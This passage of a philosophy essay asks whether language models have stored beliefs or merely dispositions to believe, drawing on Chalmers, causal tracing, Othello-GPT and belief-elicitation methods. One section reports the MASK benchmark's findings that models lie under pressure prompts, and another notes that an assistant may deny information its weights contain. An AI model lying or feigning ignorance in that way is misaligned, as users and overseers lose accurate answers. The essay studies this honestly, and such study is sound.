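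Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose using response times, but Schwitzgebel doubts that researchers could separate the time an inference takes from the time people need to understand the words. The phrase "Lucky Lager" might slow Cynthia down simply because she reads it less often than "beer". He has the same doubt about brain scans, because regions associated with inference could become active for many reasons when someone thinks about the fridge.

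Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede part of this. It may take you longer to recall the password for a website you rarely visit, which you have stored, than to judge whether there have been more Bush presidents or more atoms in the universe, which you have presumably never considered. They therefore predict relative times. For instance, they expect people to reach a stored representation more easily if they have used it since storing it than if they haven't. This could be tested with facts people learn in the laboratory, but the test would compare stored facts with one another, so it would not show which of Cynthia's beliefs are stored.

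Klempner also questions what a fast answer would show. Many people learned by rote that the sun is 93 million miles away. If they confirm this faster than they confirm that trees do not light up, that may be because they have memorised a string of words. People also act on many beliefs they have never put into words, and she cannot see how timing would show which of those are stored and which are derived.

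Another proposal distinguishes core beliefs from virtual ones by what they cause. It holds that a core belief that there are teabags in the cupboard helps to make someone open the cupboard, while virtual beliefs cause nothing. Klempner replies that the belief about trees has as much potential to cause behaviour as the belief about the sun, because a question about either will get an answer. This reply is weaker, since a person's answer about trees could come entirely from other things they know about trees, just as Mary's answer about eighteen feet could come from her knowledge of her height. To show that the additional belief had done something, one would need an effect that the person's other knowledge could not produce.

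No known experiment on people separates stored beliefs from tacit ones. This doesn't establish that the distinction is fake, as Schwitzgebel concludes, because psychologists may lack the means to find it in a brain. A neural network could be easier to test, since researchers can read and change its weights. Without such evidence, though, it is unwise to base a verdict about any particular claim on the assumption that people have stored it.

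### A chess program and its queen

All versions of the standard answer assume that a belief is either stored or derivable from something stored. Dennett doubted this because of a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it also contained nothing from which that could be swiftly derived.

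Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000) describes how this could happen, following a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Cummins. Suppose the program prefers to move its less valuable pieces first and to make aggressive moves. Early in a game, the less valuable pieces can make few aggressive moves, so the second preference tends to bring out the stronger pieces, including the queen, although neither preference is specifically about the queen or the opening.

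The example shows that behaviour can be stable and predictable without corresponding stored content. It is less clear that the program has a belief, and Chandler thinks it would be more natural to say that it *wants* its queen out early. According to Chandler, both Cummins and Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of representationalism, treated the case as procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something. Fodor was willing to let people attribute beliefs without a matching representation, but he denied that such beliefs could explain what anyone does.

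The same thing can happen with people. A student may always sit in the back row because she arrives late and dislikes climbing over other people's legs. A friend could predict where she will sit by supposing that she thinks the back row is best, even if she has no opinion about it. According to the encyclopedia, if representationalists counted every such pattern as a belief, their view would risk collapsing into dispositionalism or interpretationism, the views it is meant to oppose.

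Dispositionalists also cannot count every pattern of behaviour as a belief. Chandler considers the objection that the planets would then believe Kepler's laws, since they move as the laws describe. One answer is that a planet's motion, unlike the behaviour of an organism or a chess program, is not adapted to anything. Another answer, which fits dispositionalism better, is that belief involves a broad pattern rather than a single habit. The program brings out its queen, but it would not advise another player to do the same or reconsider after losing the queen ten times in a row. The student would not be surprised to hear that the front row has a better view.

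### Other accounts of tacit belief

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman says that a person implicitly believes things they have not explicitly represented but can easily infer. Someone who explicitly believes that the earth has exactly one sun implicitly believes that it does not have two, or three. Harman also holds that people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivialities, so it is sensible to leave such beliefs implicit. His account handles the planets and Cynthia's beer well. But a person who knows the rule can easily infer that 112 is not divisible by 3, so the account has the same problem with (B) as swift derivability does. Harman offers easy inference only as an example of how a belief can be implicit. That allows for other ways, but he gives no means of excluding the belief about 112.

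Mark Crimmins, in "Tacitness and Virtual Beliefs" (1992), drops the requirement of derivability. On his account, a person tacitly believes something when it is *as if* they explicitly believed it. This fits the examples much better. If you had stored the fact that 112 is not divisible by 3, you would not need to add the digits, and you might notice at once that 112 chairs will not go into three equal rows. Most people would not notice, so it is not as if they had stored it. In the planets example, it is as if people had stored the belief about 16,423, since they would react to a report of twenty thousand planets just as someone with the stored belief would. The same goes for Cynthia and her beer. The chess program plays as if it had stored a rule about its queen, but in other respects it is not as if it had.

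The weak point of Crimmins's account is the phrase "as if". A person who had stored the claim about 16,423 might confirm it slightly faster than someone who has to compare two numbers. If that difference matters, (C) is not a tacit belief, and if it doesn't, Crimmins needs to say which differences do. Once he specifies the relevant reactions, his account looks a lot like dispositionalism. The main difference is that it still treats explicit beliefs as the standard for comparison.

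Other philosophers have questioned the assumption that a stored representation resembles a sentence. A single map can represent many facts at once. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a map of the solar system with eight planets on it seems to represent that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10 and so on, with no need for tacit beliefs. Maps also explain why changing one belief seems to change many others effortlessly. Moving a mountain five kilometres north on a map also changes its distance from the coast, whereas rewriting the sentence "the mountain peak is 15 km north of the river" leaves every other sentence unchanged until you work out the consequences.

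Maps have the opposite faults to sentences. One map cannot easily show Lewis's street and railroad as he believed them to be, because the two would have to be both parallel and at right angles. A map also cannot easily leave details open, whereas the sentence "there are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves open the number and shape of the lakes. And a map may contain more than a person believes. Any good map of the western United States shows that Reno, Nevada, lies west of Los Angeles, but this surprises many people who know roughly where both cities are. Either their mental maps are accurate enough to place Reno correctly, in which case they had the information and did not believe it, or their mental maps are not much like printed ones.

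Cynthia's map of the kitchen would show where the bottles are and how many there are, but it would need labels for the brand and the price. It would not help with the claim about 112 unless she also had a mental number line with every third number marked. Even with a map of the planets, someone has to count the dots and compare the total with 16,423, which looks like deriving the claim again. The map does explain how one representation can supply so many answers.

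Dispositionalists do not need to explain how a person stores a billion beliefs. In their view, Cynthia has one complicated set of dispositions, including a readiness to walk to the fridge when she wants a beer, and the billion sentences describe that set in different ways, so nobody has to count them. Someone who has never considered whether 112 is divisible by three lacks most of the dispositions that go with believing it isn't, because they would happily plan to put 112 chairs in three equal rows. They already have nearly all the dispositions that go with the belief about the planets.

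Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that this leaves out what causes behaviour. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and a disposition likewise needs an event to trigger it. In their view, that event is the activation of a representation, so the representation explains the behaviour. A dispositionalist can accept that some representation is active when Cynthia gets up, but deny that its content must match the belief we attribute to her. The chess program supports this reply, because its internal states caused its moves and none of those states was about getting the queen out early.

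### Sorting 112 and the planets

Take an adult who knows the digit rule and knows that there are eight planets, but has never considered either (B) or (C). The accounts give these results:

| Account | (B) 112 is not divisible by 3 | (C) There are fewer than 16,423 planets |
|---|---|---|
| Only stored claims count | Not believed | Not believed |
| Swift derivability | Believed, unless adding three digits is too slow | Believed |
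| Harman's easy inference | Probably believed | Believed |
| Crimmins's virtual belief | Not believed | Believed |
| Map-like representation | Not believed | Believed, if reading the map does not count as inference |
| Dispositionalism | Not believed | Believed |
| Audi | Not believed | Probably not believed |

Only the two accounts based on inference count (B) as a belief, and that is the main reason to distrust them. The disagreement about (C) is harder to settle because everyone expects the same behaviour. A report of twenty thousand planets would astonish this person. For Crimmins and the dispositionalists, such reactions are enough for belief. Audi can explain the astonishment by the person's belief that there are eight planets and their grasp of numbers, without adding a belief about 16,423. Someone who thinks that people believe only what they have stored can give the same explanation.

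The results for (B) depend on who the person is. A teacher who has set divisibility exercises for thirty years may never have thought about 112, but she would wince at a seating plan that put 112 chairs in three equal rows. She reacts to the number much as other people react to twenty thousand planets, so Crimmins and the dispositionalists have good reason to say that she believed (B) all along. Audi could still say that she forms the belief when she sees the plan, quickly and without noticing.

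## Deciding what would count as a belief in a language model

The disputes about 112 and the planets concerned a person who everyone agreed had beliefs. With a language model, it is uncertain whether anything has beliefs and, if so, what does. Before running any test, a researcher therefore needs an account of belief that could apply to a network and must specify whether the candidate believer is the trained model, one instance of it, or a character it plays.

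### Weights, activations and "p or q"

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional attitudes in its weights. Attitudes here include desires as well as beliefs. Occurrent attitudes are active at a given time, while dispositional attitudes are usually inactive but can become active. His example of a dispositional belief is claim (A), that Paris is the capital of France, which he believes even when he is asleep. The comparison with sleep suits a language model because its weights stay the same between conversations, while its activations last only as long as it is processing a text.

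Chalmers draws the distinction as part of a larger project he calls thought logging. A thought logger would examine an AI system's computations and list the system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning and a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win. One obstacle is that the list may be endless. Chalmers suggests that a system that believes p arguably has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every q, since "p or q" is true whenever p is. A model that believed (A) would then also believe "Paris is the capital of France or zebras wear overcoats".

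There are a huge number of such sentences, even short ones. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the meaningful ones would still far outnumber the weights of any model. Chalmers proposes to shorten the log by including only occurrent attitudes, only the most significant ones, or only those that meet a chosen criterion. These restrictions are sensible, but the model would still have all the beliefs that the log left out.

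This leaves out the work a system must do to turn a dispositional attitude into an occurrent one. Believing p differs from believing things that imply p. Someone who accepts the axioms of geometry does not believe every theorem, because some of the proofs would take them years to find. The difference matters for people and language models because they do not see every consequence at once. Making an exception for "p or q" because the step from p is so short would bring back the test of swift derivability, which has the same problem with 112 in a model as in a person.

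A researcher also cannot tell whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out simply by measuring how much computation the answer took. In most language models, a forward pass sends every token through the same number of layers and does about the same amount of arithmetic in either case. One-word answers to "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is 112 divisible by 3?" therefore take nearly the same amount of computation. Written reasoning adds forward passes, but a short derivation may fit into one. Finding out whether the network drew on something specific to the claim or reached the claim from other information is more informative than measuring the amount of computation.

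### Why "in the weights" is not enough

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, placing dispositional representations in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations that a prompt produces. This separates what is active in a model from what is inactive, but not standing beliefs from dispositions to believe, because both result from the weights.

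Let θ stand for the weights and x for a question. The probability that the model's next token is "No" is

P(No | x, θ).

Once training ends, θ stays the same, so this number has a definite value for every question that fits in the model's context, including questions nobody will ever ask. The weights determine how likely the model is to say that Paris is the capital of France, and also how likely it is to say that dividing 48,611 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3. If a model had a standing belief whenever its weights would produce the answer, it would already believe everything it was ever going to assert and would have no dispositions to believe.

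We would not accept this reasoning about people, because the state of a person's brain just before a question explains both the beliefs they already hold and their ability to form new ones, such as the one about "Wednesday".

Chalmers may mean only that the weights encode every dispositional belief, not that everything they produce is such a belief. His definition supports this weaker reading, since an attitude has to exist before it can become active. To apply this reading, a researcher would need to know when the weights encode a claim and when they merely enable the model to reach it.

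Activations can represent things that the weights never stored, so finding a claim in the activations would not show that the network had a dormant belief in it beforehand. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without including the rules or a description of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. Chalmers adds that when researchers changed the activations for a black tile on a square to those for a white one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. So the activations represented the position, and the network used them. But the position came from the moves in that game, and the network had no dormant belief about it beforehand.

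People, too, may make an occurrent judgement without having the matching dispositional belief. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses someone who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. He thinks this person judges that the races are equal but, dispositionally, is somewhere between believing it and not believing it.

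### Whether some weights store particular facts

A defender of the weights proposal could reply that some weights may encode particular facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, while others are used for inference in general. A standing belief would then be a claim that specific weights encode.

The best-known evidence for this comes from *causal tracing*, a method for finding where a network handles a fact. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-J, an early language model:

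1. They gave the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saved its activations as it answered "Paris".
2. They ran it again with corrupted activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answered "Paris".
3. They restored the original activations in one place at a time, to see which of them brought "Paris" back.

Certain activations in a middle layer usually mattered most, apart from the last step before the output. Researchers can also adjust the weights in that layer so that the model says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edited model then also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome.

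The advice about flights is impressive because it suggests that the edit changed more than one sentence. But Chalmers points out that the change is fragile. If you give the edited model "Rome has a tower called", it does not continue with "The Eiffel Tower", as a person who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome could. The method also seems to pick up words rather than concepts, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately.

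Tracing is also limited as evidence of storage. A researcher could apply the same three steps to "The remainder when you divide 112 by 3 is", and some activations would almost certainly matter more than others. This would show where in the network the processing that most affected the answer took place, but not whether the network recalled the answer or calculated it.

A better version of the reply is based on how the network gets from question to answer, rather than on what each weight does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain a distinction that the philosopher Nicholas Shea drew for this purpose. A *content-specific* computation depends on the particular contents involved, as when a model has learned to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Other computations, such as inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q", follow the same procedure whatever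 the content. So a model could have a content-specific link from the question about 112 to the answer "no", or it could apply a general method that it would use for any other number.

A network can change from storing answers to working them out during training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 makes 2. At first, the network got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and could do the new sums as well. It then lost the parts that had held the memorised answers. The network used its weights to answer the original sums correctly both before and after the change, but it had stored those answers only in the early stage. The experiment also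 shows that a fact can be in the training data without being stored in the finished model.

Many cases will fall in between. According to Millière and Buckner, later research suggests that Othello-GPT works out the board by combining many local rules, which sometimes conflict, rather than by following one consistent procedure. A language model might handle division in the same way, with some rules that cover a few dozen numbers and others that cover thousands. Whether it had "stored" the answer for 112 would then be a matter of degree.

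Storing a claim, even clearly, is not enough for believing it. A model trained on detective stories can output Sherlock Holmes's address, and a model trained on the open web can reproduce arguments that the earth is flat. Each has stored this material without treating it as true. Frise raised the same problem about a person who only imagined beer in the fridge. Representationalists therefore also require the representation to play the right role. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) includes among its conditions for belief that the model uses the representation to guide its output.

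Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have representations of the world, but their claim is about activations. They consider it an open question whether those representations guide behaviour steadily enough to be beliefs. The evidence is weaker still for a representationalist who wants to find standing beliefs, because it mostly concerns states that arise only when the model is processing input.

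### Beliefs as a causal model

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues represent an AI system's beliefs as a causal model, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities attached. This avoids the question of where beliefs are stored. One of their examples is an AI weather reporter that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. It gets no reading for sunshine, but it can guess whether it is sunny because sunshine affects the other readings.

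A calculation with invented numbers shows what this system would "believe" about the sun. Suppose that its causal model gives sunshine a probability of 0.5, and gives a wet reading a probability of 0.1 if the sun is shining and 0.6 if it is not. After a wet reading, the probability that the sun is not shining is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86.

The causal model contains 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, but the system has to calculate 0.86 from them. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system uses the model optimally, so "The sun is not shining" is its best guess as soon as the reading arrives, even before it has done the calculation.

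Their definition of an honest answer counts what the causal model implies, but a question can only be about the value of a variable in the diagram. A system could not answer a question about "p or q" unless the diagram had a variable for it. The probabilities in the diagram would still make "p or q" at least as likely as p, so Chalmers's endless list still arises in another form.

The other restriction is that a best guess need not be a belief. If a variable has four possible values with probabilities of 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, the honest answer is the first, even though the system gives it a 70% chance of being wrong. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead ask whether the system believes any value to be correct, but they choose to ask for its best guess. They therefore do not credit a system with believing every consequence of its model. But their definition cannot distinguish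 among claims (A) to (D), since it would treat all four as best guesses.

### Judging by behaviour

Dispositionalists don't need to examine the inside of a network to decide whether it has beliefs. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel argues that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, along with changes in thinking that can ultimately be explained in the same terms. If we consider only behaviour, robots and language models may soon qualify as believers, or may already.

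In a language model, the pattern for (A) would include saying that Paris is the capital when someone asks, correcting a user who names Lyon, suggesting Paris to someone looking for a foreign embassy in France, and rarely saying anything that implies a different capital. A model that answered only the direct question correctly would match a small part of the pattern.

The dispositionalist can thus distinguish standing beliefs from dispositions to believe without appealing to the weights. Suppose someone asks a model to plan a hall with 112 chairs in three equal rows. A model that writes out the plan, but answers correctly when asked whether 112 is divisible by 3, is like the person who had never considered the matter. A stronger model might object to the request every time, even if it had to work out the remainder each time. The dispositionalist would then have the same reason to credit it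 with a standing belief as to credit the teacher who winces at the seating plan with one. On this account, better reasoning can give a model more standing beliefs without adding stored facts.

Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes dispositions to have experiences, such as feeling surprised. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say in *AI Wellbeing* that, on his view, a system with the right behaviour but no experiences could still be a borderline believer. According to Chalmers, Schwitzgebel has also used "belief*" for a kind of belief that does not require consciousness. Readers who doubt that models are conscious can take the results for dispositionalism to be about belief*.

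Interpretationists also judge by behaviour, but they ask which beliefs would best explain it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the idea that a language model is like a library, which passes on information without having any views. They point out that this idea makes it hard to explain how a model can make up a new name and use it to refer to something. Interpretationists have a simple explanation, that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. On their view, having beliefs does not require consciousness or even much intelligence, so quite simple creatures could have them.

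On this view, an agent has beliefs only if it also has desires, because a belief explains an action only together with something the agent wants. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is a good case that coding agents, language models that can write and run programs over many steps, have both. An agent may draw up a plan, test its code and change course when a test fails, and it is natural to explain this by what it believes about the code and what it wants to achieve. But small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to attribute one stable set of goals to it.

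An interpretationist has to be careful with (B), because interpreters usually assume that a system is fairly rational, and a perfectly rational agent would believe every truth of arithmetic. But if the model would accept the plan for three equal rows, attributing a belief about 112 to it leads to a wrong prediction. The interpreter should instead say that the model can divide by 3 but sometimes does not use that ability.

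With (C), attributing the belief doesn't lead to wrong predictions, since a model that knows there are eight planets will behave as if there were fewer than 16,423. But it doesn't improve the predictions either. An interpretationist could leave the belief out for simplicity, but few would deny that the model has it if someone asked.

### The sceptical view

Some philosophers and computer scientists object that all of these accounts take for granted that a language model can have beliefs. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan says that a language model only predicts how a given fragment of text might go on. If you type "The capital of France is", you learn which words are likely to come next in human writing, not what the model thinks about France, if it thinks anything at all.

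Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the larger system built around it, such as a chatbot. The ordinary idea of belief applies to agents that can check their beliefs against the world, so it fits a bare model badly. It fits better when a model can use tools, see images or control a robot. A sceptic of this kind would say that the bare model believes none of the four claims, but would leave open what a larger system believes.

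Millière and Buckner think that a common version of this argument commits what they call the redescription fallacy. People who make it start from the fact that developers train models to predict tokens and conclude that the models do nothing else. This ignores the later stages of training, which reward other things. It also treats the training goal as a full description of how a system works. For example, researchers trained Othello-GPT only to predict moves, but it does so partly by keeping track of the board.

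Sceptics also point to simple mistakes. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply that a model can fail at a task for reasons other than lacking the ability. Some models have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but the software may split the word into three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so that the model never receives the letters individually. The problem would then lie in the model's input more than in its reasoning. They think that people may attribute beliefs and desires to chatbots unless there is a specific reason not to, though they urge more caution about consciousness.

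The replies show that the sceptical arguments are not decisive, but they don't prove that models have beliefs. A researcher can study the distinction between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe without settling whether models have beliefs. Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind, so even a thermostat can represent the temperature. A sceptic could accept that a model either had some information in usable form before a question or had to work it out, but refuse to call either one belief. Developers who want to know why a model wrote a program with a security flaw would still need to know which was the case.

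### Choosing the believer

In his later work *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls this entity a thread and credits it with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A thread is close to an instance. Hardware is a poor candidate because a company can send successive messages in the same conversation to different machines, just as an online document remains the same document when its host moves it to another server.

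The choice between the trained model and an instance of it affects what one can say about belief. If a user tells a chatbot that France moved its capital to Lyon this morning, that instance may start to plan around Lyon, while thousands of others still answer "Paris". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the question of where the interlocutor physically is reasonably interesting but thinks it leads to a dead end. That may be right for most purposes other than attributing belief.

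Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that treating each conversation as a separate agent could also explain why models seem unstable. One instance might want to win at chess and have no interest in poetry, while another writes poems. Each would have consistent beliefs and desires, even though the trained model would not. Alternatively, they say, the model may have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its statements vary because it does not always say what it believes.

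A character's beliefs are not always those of the instance that plays it. Suppose a user asks a model to play a schoolteacher living in 1960. The teacher will say that Paris is the capital of France and that there are nine planets, since astronomers then counted Pluto. The teacher cannot know who sang "Superstition", because the song came out in 1972. The model's weights still hold that information, and the instance may use it to keep the teacher from mentioning the song. One instance can even write a conversation between two characters who disagree.

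Most chatbots also play a character by default, a helpful assistant with a name. Because this assistant usually tries to say what is true, people easily take its statements for the beliefs of the trained model. That is often harmless with (A), but riskier when developers have trained the assistant to avoid a subject, since the weights may contain information that the assistant says it lacks.

### What follows from fixed weights

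When a person works something out, the one who was ready to form the belief is also the one who ends up with it. In a language model these can come apart, because answering questions does not change the weights. With t₀ as the moment before a question and t₁ as the moment after the answer, the argument runs as follows:

1. To form a belief in response to a question is to lack it at t₀ and have it at t₁.
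2. The weights are exactly the same at t₀ and t₁.
3. So if the trained model is just its weights, it cannot form a belief by answering a question.

Any belief the question produces must therefore belong to the instance, which does change, because its context now contains the question and the answer. The belief lasts only as long as the conversation.

The weights are ready to produce instances that form the belief, but they don't form it themselves. The iron nail becomes magnetic itself, whereas the weights are like a factory that makes magnets without becoming magnetic. If developers later train the model on a transcript of the conversation, the new weights may store the answer, but training will have changed them.

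An instance includes its context, so a researcher who opens a new conversation with the question creates the instance and asks the question at the same moment. There is then no t₀ before the question at which the instance could have held the belief. It is better to start with an unrelated task and then ask. Many chatbots start with instructions from the developer, which would also work as long as they do not mention the claim.

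Some philosophers would go further and deny that the weights have any beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein consider an argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton. She holds that you believe something only if you ought to change your mind when you get strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do something only if you can. The weights cannot respond to evidence after training, so a model seems to have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation. For example, a model often does better when asked for Marie Curie's nationality if it is first given those of Einstein and Gandhi. They conclude that Helton's argument could leave a model with occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones, because the representations in its weights would guide what it does but never change in response to evidence.

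This argument implies that even "Paris is the capital of France" is not a standing belief of the trained model. That seems too strict. If a brain injury prevented someone from forming lasting new memories, you could persuade them in the morning that a childhood friend had moved house, but by the afternoon they would give the old address again. They would still seem to have a standing belief about where the friend lived, even though they could not permanently correct it, and one could say the same of the weights.

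The argument from fixed weights also has an exception. Developers can give a language model a file where it saves notes to read later. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents of this sort that Park and colleagues (2023) placed in a simulated town called Smallville. A program records each agent's observations as sentences in a "memory stream", and the language model uses the relevant ones to plan the agent's next day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in its memory stream. An agent that worked out the remainder for 112 and saved it would keep the result as a person does.

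A researcher can easily check whether the claim is in the agent's file. But probably nobody has written "Paris is the capital of France" there, and the agent will still rely on that fact when planning a trip. The file shows what the agent has learned since it started, but not what it already believed because of its weights.

### The four claims

Suppose a model has stored (A), works out (B) by a general method, knows there are eight planets but has never come across (C), and has learned the two halves of (D) separately. It answers all four questions correctly, and each instance has unrelated text in its context before the question. In the table, "standing" means the believer already held the claim, and "formed" means the question produced the belief.

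| Account | Believer | (A) Capital of France | (B) 112 and 3 | (C) Planets | (D) Singer's mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the weights would produce | Trained model | Standing | Standing | Standing | Standing |
| Representationalism, counting only stored claims | Trained model | Standing, if the model treats it as true | Not believed | Not believed | Not believed |
| Representationalism, counting only stored claims | Instance | Standing, if the model treats it as true | Formed | Formed | Formed |
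| Dispositionalism | Trained model | Standing, if most instances fit the pattern | Standing only if most instances would use it unprompted | Standing, if most instances fit the pattern | Standing only if most instances would use it unprompted |
| Dispositionalism | Instance | Standing | Formed, unless it would have used the claim unprompted | Standing | Formed, unless it would have used the claim unprompted |
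| Interpretationism | Instance | Standing | Formed, unless an earlier belief predicts its behaviour better | Standing | Formed, unless an earlier belief predicts its behaviour better |
| Dispositionalism or interpretationism | Schoolteacher in 1960, as a character | Standing | Formed, unless the teacher would have used it unprompted | Standing, with nine planets | Not believed |
| Causal model with optimal use | AI system | Already its best guess | Already its best guess | Already its best guess | Already its best guess |
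| Scepticism | Trained model alone | Not believed | Not believed | Not believed | Not believed |

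## Asking the model and interpreting its answers

The simplest way to find out whether a model believes something is to ask it. A yes is evidence of belief because of the link between asserting a claim and believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. According to *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the usual explanation is that people who assert a claim present themselves as believing it or having grounds for it, so the second half of the sentence clashes with the act of asserting the first.

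Zheng and colleagues tested 12 language models on sentences like Moore's. Nearly all the models ranked these sentences as people do, below ordinary sentences and above contradictions. The models also accepted the sentences much more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. But what they inferred about a speaker did not match what they would say in the speaker's position, and their written reasoning often cited the known rule about Moore's paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. A model that adds "and I do believe this" may therefore only be following a rule about which words go together, so a researcher learns more by asking it about Paris than by asking what it believes about Paris.

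### Repeating and rewording the question

One answer is weak evidence because each token is sampled at random. The researcher should ask many times, in many wordings, and use a new instance each time so that no answer influences the next. For (A), the wordings might include "Is Paris the capital of France?", "True or false: France's capital is Paris" and "Is it a mistake to call Paris the capital of France?" A model that accepts the claim has to say no to the last question, which guards against mistaking a general tendency to say yes for acceptance.

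Counting answers separately for each wording helps distinguish models that have the same overall rate of assent. Suppose we ask two models about a claim 100 times each, using each of ten wordings ten times, and both assent 70 times. The first assents about seven times in ten whatever the wording, so it has no settled answer. The second always assents to seven of the wordings and never to the other three. Its answers are settled, but they depend on something in the phrasing, such as a confusing negative or a hint that the questioner expects a no.

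A person can assent to a claim with perfect consistency and still lack the other dispositions that belief involves. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Kaipeng, whom the Stoics have convinced that death is not bad. He sincerely says so whenever he thinks about it, and he can give the arguments. Yet he trembles on the battlefield, and not just because he expects pain. He would pass any test of assent, but a dispositionalist would say that he only partly believes that death is not bad.

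Stable answers also don't show when the belief began. A pocket calculator gives the same remainder every time someone divides 112 by 3, even though it has not stored the answer.

### How MASK decides what a model believes

Researchers who study lying need to know what a model believes, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,500 examples designed to separate lying from ignorance. Each has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it.

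Ren and colleagues also ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model records which side each reply takes. If the neutral answers agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief and count a contrary statement under pressure as a lie. If the answers conflict, or the model gives no definite answer, they record "no belief" and do not count a lie, regardless of the model's output under pressure.

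On this measure, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Newer models have since replaced both. To check the procedure, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated verdict in 86.4% of cases.

Recording "no belief" makes sense when the aim is to avoid false accusations of lying, but the label covers several situations. The model might have no view, or it might work out the answer each time and make a mistake once. It might also have a settled belief that one of the questions did not elicit.

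Three matching answers are also easier to get than they sound. If a model says yes with a probability of 0.7 on each independent attempt, all three answers will match with a probability of

0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.343 + 0.027 = 0.37.

So an unsettled model would pass this part of the check more than a third of the time. The indirect questions make the whole test harder to pass.

These checks also come closer to what a dispositionalist would want. Ren and colleagues say that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should use that belief when someone in the south of France asks for directions to the capital. Still, a model could pass every check on (B) by doing the sum correctly each time. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often. The researchers take this as support for studying beliefs in language models, but the same trend would appear if larger models were better at working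 out answers.

MASK also assumes that a model answers honestly when nothing pushes it to lie. If developers had trained a model to deny some fact in every conversation, its answers to neutral prompts would all deny it, and the benchmark would record the denial as the model's belief.

### Strength of belief from the next token

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities do not have to estimate them by repeating the same question. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses these probabilities to define how strongly a model believes a claim. Its proposal, the *Minimal Assent Connection*, starts with the probability that the next token will be "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?"

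That number alone would be too low, for two reasons. The model might assent in other words, such as "indeed", or it might avoid the question. Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to assent, as(p), and all those that amount to dissent, ds(p). The strength of belief, or *credence*, is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model gives assenting replies a total probability of 0.36, dissenting replies 0.04, and replies such as "I can't discuss that" 0.60. Its credence is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9, although it would assent only 36% of the time. Researchers can approximate this credence by counting only "yes" and "no".

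The definition does not require the credences for a claim and its negation to add up to 1. A model biased toward answering yes could have a credence of 0.9 in both. Hofweber and colleagues would call this a failure of rationality in the model rather than a fault in the measure. Researchers therefore have good reason to ask about the negation too.

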